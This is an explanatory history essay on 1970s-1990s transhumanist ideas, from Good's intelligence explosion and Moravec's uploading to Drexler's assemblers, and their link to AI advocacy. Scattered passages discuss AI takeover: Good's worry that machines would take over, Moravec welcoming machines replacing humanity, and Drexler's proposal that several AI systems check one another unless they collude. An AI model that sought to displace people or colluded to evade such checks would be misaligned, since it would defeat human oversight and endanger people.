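# Transhumanist Hopes for an Endless Future in the 1980s and 1990s, and Their Influence on AI Advocacy

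## Before 1986: where the hope of life without limits came from

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. It has older roots, but its modern form dates from the 1980s and 1990s, when a small number of engineers, computer scientists and philosophers, many of them in California, argued that molecular machines, thinking machines and copying human minds into computers would end scarcity and involuntary death. Several of them hoped this would happen within their lifetimes.

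Some readers of this literature founded the first organisations that set out to build a superhuman AI. Some, including a few of those founders years later, were among the first to warn that such a machine might kill everyone. People who expected AI to end death and poverty came to lead both the call to build it and the warning against it. Part of the explanation predates the famous books.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
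|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | The view that people may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits | Taking a drug to stop ageing itself, with no disease to cure |
| Indefinite lifespan | A life with no fixed biological end, which accident or choice may still end | A healthy woman of 300 who can still die in a plane crash |
| Post-scarcity | A condition in which goods are so cheap to make that nobody lacks them for want of labour or money | A house that costs about as much as a glass of tap water |
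| Cryonics | Preserving a person after legal death in the hope that later technology can repair and revive them | A body in liquid nitrogen, waiting for better medicine |
| Uploading | Copying the working pattern of a brain into a computer so that the mind continues there | A man whose body dies on Tuesday and who answers his letters on Wednesday |
| Superintelligence | An intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field | One program that outdoes the best physicist at physics and the best diplomat at diplomacy |

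### The word, the freezer and the last invention

The British biologist Julian Huxley made the word "transhumanism" widely known, but he meant something milder by it than his successors did. Huxley's *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015) compares humanity to a managing director of evolution, appointed without being asked and unable to refuse. Humanity's job is to realise human possibilities as fully as it can. Huxley thought that most people live far below their capacity and that human life had so far been "a wretched makeshift". His remedies were attractive towns, better education and techniques of spiritual development. The essay doesn't propose abolishing death or discuss thinking machines. Huxley wrote of "man remaining man", whereas later transhumanists looked forward to posthumans, beings no longer bound by human biology. He also wanted a policy to check population growth before it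 wrecked all hope of a better world, a position closer to that of the people later optimists would try to refute.

Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, added the hope of escaping death. His book *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) started the cryonics movement. Ettinger saw freezing the dead as a wager that gave them some chance of living again, while burial gave them none. Extreme cold could already halt decay, he argued, and a civilisation that lasted should one day learn to repair almost any bodily damage, including the damage from freezing.

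Patrick McCray's history *California Dreamin’* (2012) describes how members of the Cryonics Society of California froze James Bedford, a 73-year-old former psychology professor, in January 1967 in the hope that he could later be revived. McCray notes that advocates pointed to the general pace of medicine and space flight but largely left open how revival would work. It remained open until 1986, when *Engines of Creation*, by the American engineer Eric Drexler, proposed molecular machines that could repair cells.

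The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who later renamed himself FM-2030, gave the movement a way to describe its members. He taught "new concepts of the human" at the New School in New York in the 1960s, and he used "transhuman" for people whose technologies and habits put them in transition to whatever comes after humanity. He published his manifesto, *Up-Wingers*, in 1973.

The idea from this period that matters most for AI came from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one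 better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

Good's definition establishes the first step of his argument, since a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines. But an explosion also requires each generation to improve on the last by enough, and soon enough, for the process to speed up instead of petering out. Good's famous passage has no premise about that. He was confident all the same. In a line from organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, an online collection, he called the machine's arrival within the twentieth century "more probable than not".

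The same collection leaves out the end of the famous passage. In the original, the sentence about the last invention includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good usually drop this clause. They also tend to drop the paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on building the machine early. In Barrat's reading, Good thought humanity was not clever enough to handle the war, pollution and nuclear arms race it faced, and wanted better thinking from any source.

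With the two sentences restored, Good looks less like a simple enthusiast, and an earlier text strengthens that impression. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion would end the need to work and might lead either to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the outcome would depend on the machines, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". This is a fair statement of what people now call alignment, and Good wrote it six years before the paper that made the idea of an intelligence explosion famous.

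In an autobiographical fragment of 1998, quoted in the New Statesman (2023), Good wrote of himself in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He had seen both outcomes as possible in 1959, so it was mainly his estimate of the odds that had changed. The reason he gave was that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

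### *The Limits to Growth* and the reply from space

The debate turned to raw materials in March 1972, when the Club of Rome, an association of businessmen, politicians and scientists, presented the report *The Limits to Growth*. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a computer model in which population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources affect one another. When growth continued as before, the model's population and industry rose past sustainable levels and then fell. *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray* (Turney, 2013) dates the predicted collapse to the middle of the twenty-first century, but the report itself predicted only that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years.

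The force of the report came from a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a reserve would last *s* years at today's rate of use, but use grows by a fraction *r* every year. Then the reserve lasts only

T = ln(1 + r × s) / r

years. One of the report's examples was chromium. Known reserves would have lasted 420 years at the rate of use of the time. With use growing by 2.6% a year they would last 95. And if prospectors found five times as much, it would last 154, so that a fivefold discovery buys 59 years. This is why the report's readers could not answer it just by pointing to undiscovered ore.

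The report's policy implications were harder to accept. *A Future without Limits*, a review in the magazine *Distillations*, summarises the report's conclusion that technical fixes without strict regulation would only delay the inevitable. McCray describes the public debate that followed over whether societies must adopt a steady-state economy, regulate births and perhaps curtail individual freedoms. Scientists and economists roundly criticised the report's methods, but the sense of limits still spread. In 1976 Governor Jerry Brown told the California assembly: "We are entering an era of limits."

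Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, proposed that people could escape the limits of Earth by living in space. In the autumn of 1969 he asked his best students whether the surface of a planet is the right place for a growing technological civilisation. He thought it made more sense to build in open space, because lifting people and goods off even a small planet such as Mars takes a great deal of energy. He designed large enclosed habitats in stable orbits between the Earth and the Moon. Electromagnetic catapults on the lunar surface would launch the building material, and the colonies would house a growing population, manufacture goods and send solar power to Earth. O'Neill estimated that the first colony would cost about $30 billion, compared with about $25 billion for the Apollo programme, though McCray notes that this estimate relied on several optimistic assumptions, including NASA's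 own cost projections.

O'Neill had a political motive too. According to Distillations, he saw the colonies as a way to avoid the near-totalitarian rules that the Club of Rome thought necessary to limit growth, since growth could move off the planet instead.

The proposal was less fringe than it now sounds. The *New York Times* put O'Neill's 1974 Princeton meeting on its front page, and NASA's Ames centre and Stanford hosted a study the following summer. In August 1977 Governor Brown told a space rally that "endless possibilities emerge" from respecting limits. Two admirers, Keith Henson and Carolyn Meinel, founded the L5 Society, named after one of the points where gravitational forces balance and a colony could stay in place. The society never had more than about 5,000 members. Most were single men, and more than two-thirds were under 35.

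One of the young men was Drexler, born in 1955 and an undergraduate at MIT, the university that had produced the model. McCray reports that he disliked the talk of limits, worked as O'Neill's research assistant and wrote on asteroid mining and solar sails. Distillations adds that he sat on the L5 Society's board. In a 1977 book on space colonies he predicted, "I probably won't die on this planet." When he later turned from outer space to molecules, he continued to challenge the idea of limits. His 1986 book, reissued in an anniversary edition as Drexler (2006), *Engines of Creation 2.0*, has a chapter titled "The Limits to Growth".

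Drexler's promise of abundance makes more sense as a reply to the Club of Rome's report, but the report was not the source of all these hopes. O'Neill put his question to his students more than two years before it came out, so it gave him something to argue against and an audience, but he already had the idea. Good had written about machines and Ettinger about death in the mid-1960s, and neither owed anything to the report. The reply also has a mathematical problem. Expanding into space increases *s*, but the formula takes a logarithm, so a thousand times as much chromium would last only about 360 years if use kept growing at the same rate. Growth at a steady percentage would use up the resources of other worlds nearly as fast as Earth's, which is a problem for any promise of life without limits.

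Meanwhile, the causes of space migration, longer life and higher intelligence were merging. After his release from prison in 1976, Timothy Leary, the psychologist and advocate of psychedelic drugs, campaigned under the slogan SMI²LE, which stood for "space migration, intelligence increase, life extension". O'Neill was careful to keep his distance from the campaign.

### Moravec's essay of 1976

Hans Moravec combined these ideas more rigorously. He was a robotics researcher at Stanford who was trying to make a vehicle steer itself using a television camera, and his program needed several minutes of computing for every frame. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay first dated July 1976, Moravec (1978) argued that AI was failing because it lacked raw computing power, and he tried to measure the shortfall.

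He made two estimates. For the first, he used the anatomy of the eye and the visual cortex to estimate that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations on a whole image every second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it at least 1.6 million times slower. He reduced this ratio to 100,000 to allow for shortcuts. For the second, he assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second. This gave 40 trillion bits per second, roughly a million times the PDP-10's figure.

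Moravec estimated that a million small computers, each somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 and costing about $1,000, might match a brain for a billion dollars. He expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, which would reduce the total to a million dollars. Machines that think as well as people could therefore appear in about ten years, and fifteen years later they might cost as little as a pocket calculator. No such machines had appeared by the end of the 1980s. His estimates concerned hardware, and the essay simply assumes that software "keeps pace".

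The final part of the essay anticipates the main themes of the next two decades. It predicts that thinking machines will work as programmers and engineers and improve themselves, as Good had described. The machines also weaken O'Neill's case for human settlements in orbit, because a robot that thrives in vacuum and hard sunlight is far cheaper to keep there than a family that needs air and gravity. Communities with more machines and fewer people expand faster, so in the long run the ratio of people to machines approaches zero, and a descendant "of our culture, but not our genes" inherits the universe.

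Moravec offered two consolations. The first was that everyone dies anyway, so people might be glad to see their culture outlive them, and a culture that held its machines back would eventually face a virus or an asteroid it could not handle. The second, "for the egomaniacs among us", was uploading. In his scenario, a surgeon, probably a machine, simulates about a hundred neurons at a time while the patient stays awake. The patient presses a button to switch between the living neurons and their simulation, and once he can feel no difference, the surgeon removes those neurons and moves on to the next group. At the end the mind is running in a computer, where it can think a thousand times faster and keep spare copies. Moravec wrote that frequent copying could make personal death "virtually meaningless". He added that people who can trade memories and skills will do so, until their individuality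 gradually dissolves into a "community mind".

Good and Moravec differ on whether the outcome depends on the machines' aims, a question that later arguments about AI returned to repeatedly. In 1959 Good thought it did, and that a machine with the aim of serving people was the way to utopia. Moravec expected that "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed" however benevolent the machines were, because costs and rates of growth would lead machines to displace people.

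## 1986: Engines of Creation argues for abundance, long life and thinking machines

While Moravec based his vision of the future on the falling price of computing, Drexler started from the more basic fact that coal and diamonds differ in how their atoms are arranged, as do cancer and healthy tissue. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) treats poverty, disease and ageing as results of handling atoms clumsily, and explores what people could do if they were able to put each atom where they wanted it. He called this "nanotechnology", a word that hardly anyone knew at the time.

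Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*. He called the book's thinking "technically sound" and judged that nanotechnology could change material life more than metals or electricity had. He also warned that everyone's wishes and fears bias their thinking about the future.

### From proteins to assemblers

Drexler took much of his evidence from the ribosome, a machine inside every living cell that reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in that order to make a protein. He compared it to the machine tools of the 1950s, which cut metal under the control of a punched tape. Some proteins work as motors, struts and bearings. Ribosomes don't seem to depend on any special property of life, because biologists had taken them apart into more than fifty kinds of molecule, mixed these in a test tube and got working ribosomes again.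 So programmable machines of molecular size are possible.

The next step was to design new proteins. By the mid-1980s, laboratory machines could make DNA to order, and bacteria could produce the protein that a gene encoded. But nobody could reliably work out which chain of amino acids would fold into a desired shape. Drexler thought some biochemists despaired too soon because they had taken on the harder problem of predicting how natural proteins fold, when those proteins had not evolved to be predictable. An engineer can choose only chains that fold in predictable ways.

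Drexler expected protein machines to build tougher machines of metal, ceramic or diamond, much as people used hands of flesh to make steel tongs. Proteins themselves make poor building material because they cook when hot and stop working when dry. The tougher machines, which he called assemblers, would build objects by placing molecules as a program directs. An assembler would hold a workpiece, bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot, let the two bond, and repeat. A chemist who stirs molecules together has little control over where on a large molecule they react, and the assembler would provide that control.

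Drexler answered the obvious objections mostly by pointing to cells. Heat makes molecules jiggle, but the DNA-copying machinery in some cells makes fewer than one error in 100 billion operations because it proofreads. Cells also live for years despite radiation damage by replacing the broken parts. To the objection that evolution would have produced assemblers if they were so useful, he replied that evolution works by small changes, and a cell can't stop functioning while it replaces all its protein machinery with something better.

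These are good answers to anyone who thinks that molecular machines can't work. They give less support to Drexler's larger claim that assemblers will build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". A ribosome makes one kind of product from about twenty kinds of parts, in water, which is weak evidence that a machine could make nearly every stable arrangement of atoms. Later critics focused on this gap in the argument. Drexler nonetheless wrote that assemblers "definitely are feasible" and that these developments would sweep the world within ten to fifty years, or between 1996 and 2036.

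### Ten hours of copying

A single assembler would be nearly useless. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would need about 1.6 billion years to build one gram of diamond. Drexler's solution was to have assemblers build copies of themselves, which would make them replicators.

Drexler's example in chapter 4 is a replicator of about a billion atoms, floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals. Placing a million atoms a second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium. Each copy then copies itself too, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion, in ten hours. The first machine working alone would make 36 copies in that time.

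| Time | Doublings | Number of machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 1 | 2 | Far too small to see |
| 10 hours | 36 | 68.7 billion | About 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 65 | 37 billion billion | Three-quarters of a tonne |
| 38 hours | 138 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | Slightly more than the Earth |

The mass figures are based on a billion carbon atoms per machine. They match Drexler's statement that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, though he added that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before. The same calculation therefore explains both the promise and the danger, depending on what raw materials the machines can use.

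Replicators would make capital cheap, since the first machine could build the rest of the factory. In the chapter's main example, a rocket engine grows in a vat. Assemblers in a milky fluid gather around a "seed" that holds the plans, link up in the shape of the engine and build it from dissolved materials. This takes less than a day and almost no human attention, and the engine weighs less than a tenth as much as a metal one. Labour would add little to the price, leaving the costs of raw materials, energy, land and design. In a letter for the anniversary edition, Drexler estimated that with raw materials at a dollar a kilogram, sheets that turn sunlight into electricity would cost about a cent per square metre, and a laptop with a billion processors about ten cents.

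Those prices cover little except materials, and somebody still has to work out where every atom goes. Drexler acknowledged this problem with his most ambitious product, the cell repair machine, which he thought would be harder to program than to build.

### Repairing the living and the frozen

Drexler reasoned that if disease consists of atoms in the wrong places, a small enough machine could put them back. He broke the job into steps and found a natural example of each. White blood cells move through tissue and viruses enter cells, so a machine could do both. Antibodies recognise molecules by touch. Digestive enzymes take damaged molecules apart, and dividing cells build every part of a cell from scratch.

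Drexler also calculated that the repair machines would fit inside a cell. If atoms were the size of small marbles, a cell would be a kilometre across, a repair device would be as big as a three-storey house, and the computer directing the devices would be thirty storeys high. The cell would have a million times the volume of one device. He reasoned that because mammalian cells build complete new cells in a few hours, machines filling a few per cent of a cell should manage even extensive repairs in days or weeks.

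The clearest worked example concerns mutations. If damage has changed one letter in every million of a cell's DNA, the human genome, with about three billion letters, contains some 3,000 errors. A machine that compares the same stretch of DNA in three cells and adopts the majority's letter can fail only where two of the three have mutated at the same spot. Drexler put the chance of that at about one in a million million. It is nearer three in a million million, because there are three possible pairs, but his conclusion holds, since the machine would leave an average of about a hundredth of an error across the whole genome. Comparing five cells makes the risk negligible.

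Drexler saw ageing as one more physical disorder. He argued that brittle bones and poor memory come from damaged molecules and disordered structures, and that machines that restored them would restore youth. He promised an indefinite lifespan but not immortality, a word he thought would "ignore the facts". If a stroke had destroyed part of the brain, machines could grow new tissue there but could not recover the memories, just as an art restorer could not rebuild a tapestry from stirred ash.

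To show who might live to see this, Drexler asked readers to imagine someone aged thirty, about his own age. According to life tables, that person would live almost fifty more years, into the 2030s. Drexler expected routine medical advances to add years, perhaps decades, and the first cell repair to add decades more. He concluded that people under thirty could expect, "at least tentatively", that medicine would overtake their ageing. Someone who was thirty in 1986 is now about seventy. American life expectancy at birth has risen from about 75 years in 1986 to about 79, and no drug has yet extended the maximum human lifespan. Nothing has refuted the forecast for the 2040s and 2050s, but the gradual gains that were supposed to keep people alive until then have been small.

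Drexler proposed cryonics, which he called biostasis, for people who would die before cell repair became available. Cell repair would provide the means of revival that cryonics had lacked, so doctors would need only to preserve the structure of tissue, above all the brain, even if the tissue could no longer function. Their successors would do the rest. Drexler thought existing techniques could preserve this structure. Biologists already pumped glutaraldehyde through tissue to lock its proteins in place for the microscope. Other chemicals could replace the water in cells, so that the tissue turned to glass when cooled instead of freezing. Mouse embryos stored in this glassy state had grown into healthy mice. He guessed that revival would take three to ten decades to develop.

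To support this, Drexler consulted two MIT professors, a biochemist and a neuroanatomist, without mentioning the medical implications. The biochemist agreed that molecular machines might one day separate and repair cross-linked proteins. The neuroanatomist agreed that long-term memory changes the number and distribution of proteins in the brain. Drexler wanted to shield the experts from emotional bias, but as a result neither of them endorsed his conclusion. A person might accept both statements and still doubt that enough of a mind survives dying, chemical treatment and decades in storage.

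Drexler dismissed the demand for a demonstration as "overwhelming arrogance" because, he thought, it assumed that medicine had nearly reached its limits. This is unfair to the sceptics, since one can expect medicine to improve enormously and still want evidence that it will improve in this particular way. His better argument was a version of Ettinger's wager.

### A working year every ten seconds

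Drexler imagined a pessimist saying it would take a hundred years to learn enough about cells to program the repair machines, a gloomier one saying a thousand, and a "committed nay-sayer" saying a million. Even if the work would take people a million years, he replied, AI systems that think a million times faster would do it in one.

In chapter 5, Drexler distinguished technical AI, which would design and build things, from social AI, which would understand people and could converse well enough to pass for human. He thought technical AI could transform the world without social AI, because a program can design an engine without understanding the people who will buy it. Social abilities have largely come first, with language models able to chat fluently before they could do much engineering.

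His main example of a program that designs was EURISKO, written by Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford. It worked with rules of thumb and could invent and test new ones. Lenat applied it to a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships within a budget, under about two hundred pages of rules. Overnight, the program designed fleets, simulated battles between them and learned from the results, and in the morning Lenat weeded out the bad ideas. In 1981 he entered the American national tournament with a fleet so odd that the other players laughed, and won every round. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with another EURISKO fleet, quite different from the first.

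Lenat credited himself with about 60 per cent of the result and the program with 40. The success also depended on the problem being unusually well suited to the program, because the rule book described the game's whole universe and simulating a battle took almost no resources. Designing a real machine is harder when the simulation leaves something out.

Drexler also proposed a cruder method, copying the structure of the brain, in case clever programming failed. Molecular instruments could reveal how nerve cells respond to one another, and engineers could build devices that respond in the same way and connect them in the same pattern. The result should think, even if nobody understood how. This resembles Moravec's uploading, but it aims to produce a thinking machine and needn't preserve any particular person. Engineers would still have to understand nerve cells well enough to decide which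 of their features matter.

Drexler derived the millionfold speed-up by comparing the parts of brains and computers. Signals travel about a million times faster along a copper wire than along a nerve, and electronic switches change state far faster than the connections between nerve cells. A brain's pattern built from such components, at a small enough size, should therefore think about a million times as fast. Drexler imagined such a machine as the size of a coffee mug, drawing fifteen megawatts and doing a year of an engineer's work every ten seconds.

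The arithmetic is correct. Ten seconds at a million times human speed equals ten million seconds of thought, or about 2,800 hours. An engineer would have to work 53 hours a week without holidays to match that in a year; an ordinary working year of 2,000 hours would take the machine seven seconds. Fifteen megawatts divided by a million is fifteen watts, slightly less than a living brain uses, so the estimate assumes that each step of thought takes roughly as much energy as it does in a brain. The ten seconds would use about 42 kilowatt-hours, a few dollars' worth of electricity. Cooling would be difficult, because to carry off fifteen megawatts, water entering at 20 degrees and leaving at boiling point would have to flow through the mug at about 45 litres a second, more than a fire hose delivers.

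Faster thought may not produce faster technology, because much of engineering consists of waiting for tests, and the waits are worse in biology. A researcher who wants to know how a repaired liver behaves after five years has to wait five years, however quickly she thinks. Drexler's partial answer was that assemblers would first build far better instruments, and that molecular devices move so fast that experiments on them would also be quick. This answer works for gears and computers but less well for cell repair machines, which were his example when he argued that a million years of work could be done in one.

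### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Drexler believed that advanced AI would arrive whether or not people wanted it. He argued that brains prove matter can think, and that since evolution made them without any insight, engineers with some insight should eventually be able to build thinking machines. No one would have to fund all the work in advance, because each slightly better design program would earn money to pay for the next. Companies and governments would also have a reason to continue, since any that stopped would fall behind their competitors. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build intelligent computers, had already prompted rival programmes in the United States and Britain.

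Drexler made the same argument about assemblers, saying that each step would bring the next within reach and carry "immediate rewards". He thought only "worldwide destruction or worldwide controls" could end the race. He expected that people who saw the danger but not the inevitability would waste their effort on local bans.

The exception for worldwide controls matters because the argument shows only why one company or country cannot stop the race by leaving it. The main competitors might still be able to agree to stop together, depending on how well they could inspect one another. Drexler was pessimistic about that because molecular research needs no conspicuous installations, but this is a political judgement and much less secure than his point about brains. His pessimism can also affect what people do, since someone who believes a technology is unstoppable has little reason to oppose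 it and good reason to try to develop it first.

### "A chance to try"

In the final chapter, Drexler wrote that people could use the resources of the solar system to harvest a trillion times as much power as they then used and create a million times the land area of the Earth. Cell repair, he wrote, would make perfect health and indefinitely long lives possible for everyone.

The figure for power is less extreme than it looks, since humanity used roughly ten trillion watts in the mid-1980s, and a trillion times that is under 3 per cent of the Sun's output. But if power use grew by 2.6 per cent a year, the rate *The Limits to Growth* gave for chromium use, it would reach that level in about 1,080 years. Drexler warned that the growth of replicators, "such as people", can overrun any finite supply, and he gave a chapter to limits that no technology removes. But he denied that early deaths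 would help, since exponential growth stays exponential whether people die young or live indefinitely.

Drexler's account of how to share the wealth is thinner. He wrote that universal wealth "will require only" that people someday divide the unclaimed resources of space so that everyone gets a significant share, but agreeing on that division would be a huge political task.

Drexler was wary of utopias and didn't want to design one. He imagined that some people might change their bodies beyond recognition, while others might live in a nearly Stone Age village, tending engineered plants whose molecular machinery they understood no better than their ancestors understood yeast. Some would "simply cure their warts" and go fishing. He thought an open future would leave room for all of them, and that the task for now was to "seek a chance to try".

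The reason for this modesty was that Drexler thought the dangers of molecular technology roughly balanced its promise. Five of the book's fifteen chapters come under the heading "Dangers and Hopes", and he considered the technology more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He thought the main uncertainty for someone in biostasis was whether humanity would survive long enough to revive them. He assumed that it would, explaining that assuming failure would discourage the efforts that might prevent it.

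Chapter 11 warns that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days. Drexler reported that people who followed the subject called this the "gray goo" problem, a name that the computer scientist Bill Joy later helped make notorious. The point of the name was that replicators able to destroy all life might be less interesting than a weed.

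Drexler made the same point about AI. Advanced AI systems might gain enough knowledge and power to displace humanity, depending on their natures and goals, but winning such a competition would not make them better than the losers in any other respect. Drexler thus sided with Good against Moravec in holding that the machines' aims matter and that their ability to replace people is no reason to welcome it.

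Drexler feared governments at least as much. States have always needed their people as workers and soldiers, but a state with assemblers and advanced AI could do without both, and without engineers and administrators too. He observed that such a state could discard its subjects instead of having to control them, as earlier tyrants did. The passage describes a society in which most people have lost their bargaining power because everything has become cheap, which could happen without any machine malfunctioning.

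Drexler took his first remedy from ordinary engineering practice. Aircraft designers build reliable systems from unreliable parts by using several components of different designs, so that one flaw doesn't disable them all. Drexler similarly wanted several AI systems to check one another's work, so that a bad plan would get through only if they all erred together or colluded. How much protection this gives depends on how different the systems are, since those with similar designs and training may miss the same errors.

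Drexler proposed studying assemblers in tiny sealed laboratories that would let information, but not matter, pass in and out. Researchers could learn what assemblers do while the assemblers stayed inside, and any attempt to break in would destroy the contents. He also proposed active shields for the world outside, which would be defensive systems with built-in limits on their use for attack. One kind would work like an immune system for the planet, with machines that hunt down dangerous replicators.

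The shields create a tension in Drexler's plan, because they have to be built before the threats appear, using the same technology that creates the threats. Drexler therefore wanted the democracies to cooperate, keep a lead in the technology and use it to put defences in place. He admitted that some people would see the shields as a threat to peace. A rival government might, since it would have only the democracies' word that the machines spreading around the world were purely defensive.

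In a 1990 afterword, Drexler called his earlier discussion of runaway replicators misleading and argued that they would not arise by accident. A simple industrial replicator would depend on a vat of special chemicals, as a car depends on petrol, and no accident could enable a car to "refuel from tree sap". Someone would have to design a replicator for the wild on purpose. He wrote that abuse remained an enormous problem.

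In the same afterword, Drexler says he never meant to promote nanotechnology, only understanding of it. He still argues that serious development should begin soon, because serious debate would not start until serious work did. If the work started early, while the supporting technology was still poor, progress would be slow and there would be more time for debate.

The argument is clever but has two weak points. An early start may also bring the dangerous stage forward, in which case the extra years of debate are taken from the years before anyone was in danger. The argument also depends on people using the extra time. To outsiders, someone who wants others to understand a technology and thinks they should start building it soon is also hard to tell from a promoter.

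### What became of the assembler

According to *Part I*, the Foresight Institute's history of itself, Drexler co-founded the organisation when the book came out, to secure the benefits of such technologies while avoiding careless or malicious misuse. The book also reached readers outside science. COMPUTE! (1987), a magazine for home-computer owners, assured its readers that Drexler was no mystic and cited Minsky's support. Hans Moravec reviewed the book for *Technology Review*, and its younger readers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later set out to build a superintelligence. A critique in Whole Earth Review (1990) compared the book to a manifesto and called the movement around it a cult.

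The technical case grew stronger in 1992, when Drexler published *Nanosystems*, a book of detailed engineering calculations. *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, faults his later work but rates *Nanosystems* as his best book and finds little in it that is likely to be very wrong. In 1998 Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics, gave the keynote at Foresight's conference. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) called the meeting a raging success and asked whether the field would now leave Drexler behind.

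In 1986 Drexler had worried that his ideas would "split up as they travel", so that the promise would spread without the danger or the danger without the remedies. Something like that happened. By his later account, researchers who worked on fine particles, coatings and thin fibres found that interest in their work multiplied once they called it nanotechnology. Meanwhile, films and novels turned the self-copying machines into bugs that eat the world. When the United States began its multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, the field's new leaders could not deliver what the public had heard about and did not want to be blamed for gray goo. Drexler said the organisers gave molecular manufacturing no speakers and no money. He was not a neutral witness, but "nanotechnology" did come to mean a branch of materials science and chemistry.

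The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, made the scientific case against assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and that a machine would need a finger for each of them. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, since an atom would bond to the finger and not come off.

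Drexler replied, in an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003, that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without them, he argued, and an assembler would likewise bring a reactive molecule to the right place and let ordinary chemistry form the bond. He was correct about what he had proposed, as the first chapter of his book confirms.

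Smalley then changed his argument. He asked whether assemblers, if they work like enzymes, also work in water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. If they work without water, he asked, what chemistry do they use? Pushing two molecules together doesn't guarantee the desired reaction. Drexler cited his calculations and answered that a machine that controls position and direction can favour one reaction over others. He also had some experimental support from researchers in Osaka, who in 2003 used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. But Smalley's second question was about a whole range of reactions, and moving one atom in a laboratory is far from performing those quickly and reliably.

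Drexler thought the exchange had exposed the weakness of Smalley's case. He also welcomed a 2006 review by the National Research Council as an informed judgement at last. As he quotes it, the review committee found that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and it called for experiments. The committee therefore considered his ideas worth testing but did not confirm that they were right.

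By then Drexler had dropped the self-copying assembler from his plans because further study had convinced him that tiny free-standing replicators were needlessly complex and inefficient. He now proposed a nanofactory, a desktop machine in which fixed molecular devices pass parts along. According to the Foresight Institute, it could make a complex product in hours or days because motions at that scale are about a million times quicker than similar motions at human scale, and because the factory joins small parts into larger ones in stages. Nobody has built a nanofactory, but Drexler estimated that a ten-kilogram one could make ten kilograms of goods in hours or less.

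The first step of Drexler's path has gone much better than the rest. William DeGrado's group at DuPont designed a protein from scratch in 1988, two years after the book appeared. Scientists couldn't reliably predict how natural proteins fold until 2020, when the London company DeepMind did so with its AI system AlphaFold. So Drexler was right that engineers could begin designing proteins before scientists had learned to predict how natural ones fold. He had also quoted a biologist who took the progress of chess programs as a hint that the folding problem might be closer to a solution than people thought. DeepMind built champion game-playing programs before it turned to proteins.

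AI then changed protein design as well. Since 2023, programs that work much like image generators have designed proteins to specification, including ones that bind to a chosen target, and in 2025 researchers reported designed enzymes that carry out reactions in several steps. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for protein design, and the other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for AlphaFold. Most of this work serves medicine and chemistry, and few of the researchers are trying to build assemblers.

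Like other proteins, these work in water and fall apart in heat, and no laboratory has used them to build the tougher second generation of machines that was supposed to follow. As of December 2026, there is no general assembler or cell repair machine, and nobody has revived a person from biostasis. Drexler's fifty years end in 2036. Meanwhile, AI has advanced without assemblers, on silicon chips that factories still pattern with light.

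## 1988: Mind Children welcomes machines as humanity's heirs

Moravec's forecasts depended on cheaper computers, not on assemblers. In 1976 he thought machines might match people within about ten years. When that began to look hopeless, he reworked his figures for a book, *Mind Children* (1988). Harvard University Press published it that October, and translations into German, Spanish, Japanese, French and Portuguese followed by 1992. The "mind children" are intelligent robots, which Moravec regarded as the offspring of human minds, much as sons and daughters are of human bodies. He expected them to take humanity's place and welcomed this.

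### From the retina to the brain

Moravec based his new estimate on the retina because engineers already knew how to do some of its work with computers. As Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, explains, about 100 million light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye feed several layers of other cells, which pick out spots, lines and movement. The results travel to the brain along a million nerve fibres, and each fibre reports on its own patch of the image about ten times a second. Programs that found lines and movement in television pictures needed at least 100 computer instructions for each such result. The retina therefore does the work of

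1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second,

which was about the speed of the Cray 2, the fastest supercomputer on sale.

Moravec had to guess how to scale his estimate from the retina to the whole brain. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. He settled on a factor of 10,000, which put the brain's estimated power at ten trillion instructions a second, a million times that of a typical desktop computer of the day.

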